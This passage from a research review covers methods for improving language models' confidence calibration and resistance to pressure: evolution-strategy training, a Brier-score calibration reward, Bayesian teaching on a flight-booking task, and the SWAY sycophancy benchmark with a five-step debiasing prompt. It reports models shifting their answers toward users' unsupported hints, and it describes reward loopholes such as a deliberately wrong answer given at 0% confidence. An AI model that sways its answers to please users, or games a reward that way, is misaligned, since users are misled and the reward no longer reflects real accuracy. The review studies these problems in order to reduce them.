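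The training method, ESMA, is an evolution strategy. It makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original model towards the changes that scored well. Park and colleagues chose it because standard training can't easily pass an error signal through two separate conversations. ESMA worked better than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, but GRPO produced most of the same improvement in sensitivity.

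The effect was large in Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model. Before training, it was right on 46% of the questions it claimed to know and 33% of those it said it didn't know. After training, it was right on 70% and 31%. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagreed, the untrained model should always defer, but the trained model should keep the answers it claimed to know.

Training the same model to state calibrated confidence improved sensitivity much less than ESMA did. It reduced ECE from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, while ESMA raised AUROC to 0.75.

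Park and colleagues measured sensitivity with a version of d′:

type 2 d′ = z(share of right answers it claimed to know) − z(share of wrong answers it claimed to know)

On this measure, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). This doesn't mean the small model is better at judging itself, because the measure, unlike the M-ratio, doesn't correct for skill, and the two larger models answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly.

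The improvement carried over to three collections of factual questions outside the training set, where Qwen2.5 3B's scores rose from 0.19–0.34 to 0.60–1.17. A smaller model trained only in English also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, though by less. Training also improved the 3B model's control over when to answer. When a new prompt allowed it to reply "I don't know", its choice to answer or decline matched what it knew 78% of the time, up from 60%.

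These models' confidence may still reflect the question more than their own knowledge. Moran and Whiting found that models' predictions of their own success mostly reflect which questions are hard for all models, and ESMA could improve a model's estimate of that shared difficulty. Park and colleagues tried to rule out a related shortcut, familiarity with the subject. They trained a model on half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. It then answered about half of the questions correctly, and ESMA raised its type 2 d′ on them from 0.20 to 0.65. But if the model's correct answers were mostly to questions it had been trained on, it could score well just by recognising those questions.

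The experiments don't show what happens when someone disputes an answer. A simple test would be to give the trained and untrained models the same right and wrong suggestions after each answer. If the training helps with disagreement, the trained model should be more likely than the untrained one to give up the answers it said it didn't know and keep the others.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Models that reason step by step usually learn through a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence too, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

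reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest figure, 70%, earns the most. This holds for any probability p of being right, because the average reward simplifies to:

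average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, and overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Squaring the gap matters because if the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by always claiming 100%.

The first term, p², gives the model a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules leave this loophole open even with that point. The logarithmic score, for instance, sets no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with honest confidence would earn an average of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0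 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts and left in irrelevant ones. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

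| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

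The ordinary reward produced a model whose confidence was useless. A model with the same 63% accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50. The calibration reward improved both calibration and sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement in sensitivity carried over almost completely to other subjects, but calibration carried over less well, and its average error of 0.21 is still large.

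Training with the calibration reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty did. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to do this analysis before stating its confidence reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Models can still place too much total confidence in conflicting answers. Damani and colleagues asked the same question several times and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets. A model that is 80% confident when it answers 1932 and 70% confident when it answers 1934 has no consistent starting point for weighing an adviser's opinion.

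The prompts in these experiments left out evidence or included distracting evidence, but no one contradicted the model. Confidence that is accurate in those conditions could still be wrong after an objection, as happened with the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested. In principle, the same reward could train models to handle objections. If the prompt included an adviser's answer, the best confidence to state would be the probability that the model's answer is right given that advice, which Bayes' rule calculates. Training would need both good and bad advisers, and the model would need some way to tell them apart.

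### Learning to update from a Bayesian teacher

Researchers can also show a model how an ideal reasoner responds to evidence, rather than rewarding it for accurate confidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which one they wanted. The model has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. Without special training, models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

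The ideal reasoner, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Qiu and colleagues trained some models to copy its recommendations and others to give the user's true choice every time. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations for new sets of flights. Guessing would get 33%.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
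|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses are often wrong, especially in early rounds, yet the model learned more from them than from the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues expected this because the guesses show how to remain uncertain while evidence is scarce. The guesses may also be less noisy. After one round, a user's choice may fit a preference for either cheap or short flights. Two users with identical histories can then want different flights next, so their true choices give the model conflicting examples, while the Bayesian Assistant recommends the same flight to both.

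The models trained on flights also did better at recommending hotels and at choosing real products in a web shop, a task too complex for an exact Bayesian calculation. That makes it less likely that they had only memorised how to compare flights.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested whether the trained Gemma models track the user's preferences or only imitate good recommendations. Simple classifiers could recover estimates of those preferences from activations in the middle layers, and the estimates were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's in the model trained to copy it. Inserting that model's estimates into the model trained on true choices improved the second model's recommendations, but not to the level of the first. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both the estimates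 and how the model uses them.

The two models also made different mistakes. The model that had copied the Bayesian Assistant chose the same flight as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other model. When it chose differently, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The other model gave them 48% and 26%, so its errors were less sensible. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one of the user's choices with a random one, neither model's agreement with the Assistant changed significantly, but replacing three choices reduced agreement.

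In training, though, the user was always right about which flight they wanted, so accepting a correction was never a mistake. The task trains the models to learn from good evidence but not to resist bad evidence. The random choices test only whether the models can cope with noise, since those choices aren't attempts to persuade them of something false.

Persuasion-balanced training mixes conversations in which the model should accept a correction with others in which it should resist a misleading argument. If every training conversation contained a misleading argument, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. In an even mixture, always refusing or always giving way would earn only half marks. A fair test would also need kinds of argument that weren't in the training data, because a model could learn to recognise the style of the misleading messages without judging what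 they say.

Such training can teach a model when to change its answer without teaching it how much to change its confidence. Training the model to match an ideal observer's confidence could teach it that too. In the earlier example, a model that is 0.80 confident and hears opposing advice from a 70% accurate adviser would learn to lower its confidence to 0.63. The flight experiments didn't test this, because they measured which flights the model chose, not how confident it was in an answer after someone disputed it.

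### Reducing the pull of the user's opinion

To measure sycophancy, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked each question twice with opposite hints from the user, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". Neither hint contains an argument. The score compares how often the model says yes after each one:

S = log₁₀[(P(yes | hint towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | hint towards no) + τ)]

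If a model says yes to 60% of the questions after the first hint and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means the hints made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tended to contradict the user. The constant τ, one millionth, is there to prevent division by zero, but it largely determines the score when a model never says yes after the second hint. Mistral Large 3's highest score, 5.97, is about what a model would get by saying yes 93% of the time after the first hint and never after the second.

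In tests of six models on moral dilemmas, comparisons of two written answers and debate questions, the hint generally had a stronger effect when the user was more certain. The effect was strongest when users phrased an opinion they were certain of as an instruction ("Consider that it is certainly the case").

On the debate questions, telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them only partly and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 overcorrected, disagreeing with the user more than they would have without the instruction.

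Bhalla and Gligorić got better results with a prompt that gives ten worked examples and then takes the model through five steps. The model writes what the user's hint suggests, what it would answer if the hint were the opposite, which side seems more plausible from general knowledge, what it would answer without any hint, and its final answer. The table shows average scores on the debate questions when the user claimed to be certain. The first column is calculated from the paper's scores for four kinds of sentence.

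| | Ordinary prompt | Five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

The prompt nearly eliminated the effect in four models and halved it in Gemma. Haiku already tended to contradict users who claimed to be certain. When users said only that something was probably true, the prompt moved Haiku's score from about zero to −0.24, creating a bias that hadn't been there. With the same debate examples, the prompt also reduced sycophancy in most models on the moral dilemmas and the comparisons of answers.

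The improvement may not come from imagining the opposite hint. The ordinary prompt and the simple instruction allowed only a one-word answer, while the five-step prompt let the model reason first, and there was no comparison with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In all five worked examples where the user doubts a claim, the first step also wrongly describes the user as suggesting that the claim is true. Since the prompt works despite this error, some of its success may come from the extra reasoning or the instruction to ignore the user.

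To check that the prompt hadn't stopped a model from responding to evidence, Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidence on 100 debate questions while it used the five steps. Sonnet still responded to the evidence. When the user's hint favoured yes, it said yes about 43% of the time without evidence, 57% to 59% with supporting evidence and 28% to 32% with opposing evidence. But they didn't test Sonnet with evidence and an ordinary prompt, so the five steps might have made it less responsive. The questions also have no agreed right answers, and none of the evidence was deliberately misleading, so the test can't show whether Sonnet accepted good evidence more readily than bad.

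Models shouldn't always ignore a user's unsupported opinion, because some users know the answer. SyRoUP can use what they know by adjusting confidence according to how reliable past users were, but it doesn't change the answer. The prompts that told models to check statistics had a similar risk, because some models then trusted valid figures less too. Bhalla and Gligorić measured only yes-or-no answers, not confidence, so the five-step prompt could remove the user's influence on the answer and still leave the model's confidence too high or too low.

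### Changing the system around the model

An application can also change what the model sees, for example by having it check each source in a separate prompt before the sources are combined. Labelling documents one at a time revealed most of the conflicts in ConflictBench, and the models Pradhan and Goley tested detected some impossible statistics when shown them in isolation but accepted them in a thread.

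An ordinary program could then combine the evidence. Suppose the model is 0.80 confident that the bridge opened in 1932. An engineering register that is right 90% of the time also gives 1932, a local history page that is right 70% of the time gives 1934, and another page copies the local history page. If the model and the two original sources err independently, the odds on 1932 are 4 × 0.90/0.10 × 0.30/0.70 = 15.4, which is a confidence of 0.94. If the program mistook the copy for an independent source, it would calculate 0.87 instead.

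The program would still need to know how accurate each source is and which ones are copies, and both are hard to determine. Checking documents separately can also miss an explanation that requires reading them together, such as two dates referring to different events. The experiments support separate checking as a way to find problems, but they didn't test whether the whole procedure improves answers or the calibration of confidence.

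Damani and colleagues tested a way to settle disagreements among a model's own answers. Their trained model answered each question several times, and each answer counted as a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence in it. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than a simple majority vote or choosing the single most confident answer. The method can't correct an error that the model makes confidently every time, and it gives the model no way to judge how much to trust other sources.

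Another option is to calculate confidence from the original question alone, leaving out the user's objections. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this kept calibration almost unchanged after pushback. As a general remedy, it would not allow selective updating, because it also leaves out any good evidence the user provides.

The last option is to present the model's earlier answer as someone else's. Gemma 3 12B's bias towards its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model, but Kumaran and colleagues were looking for the cause of the bias and didn't test this as a remedy. Used alone, it could make the model handle disagreement worse, because Gemma's bias towards its visible answer offset its overreaction to opposing advice. An application that removed the bias would also have to correct the overreaction, for instance by calculating the change in confidence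 outside the model.
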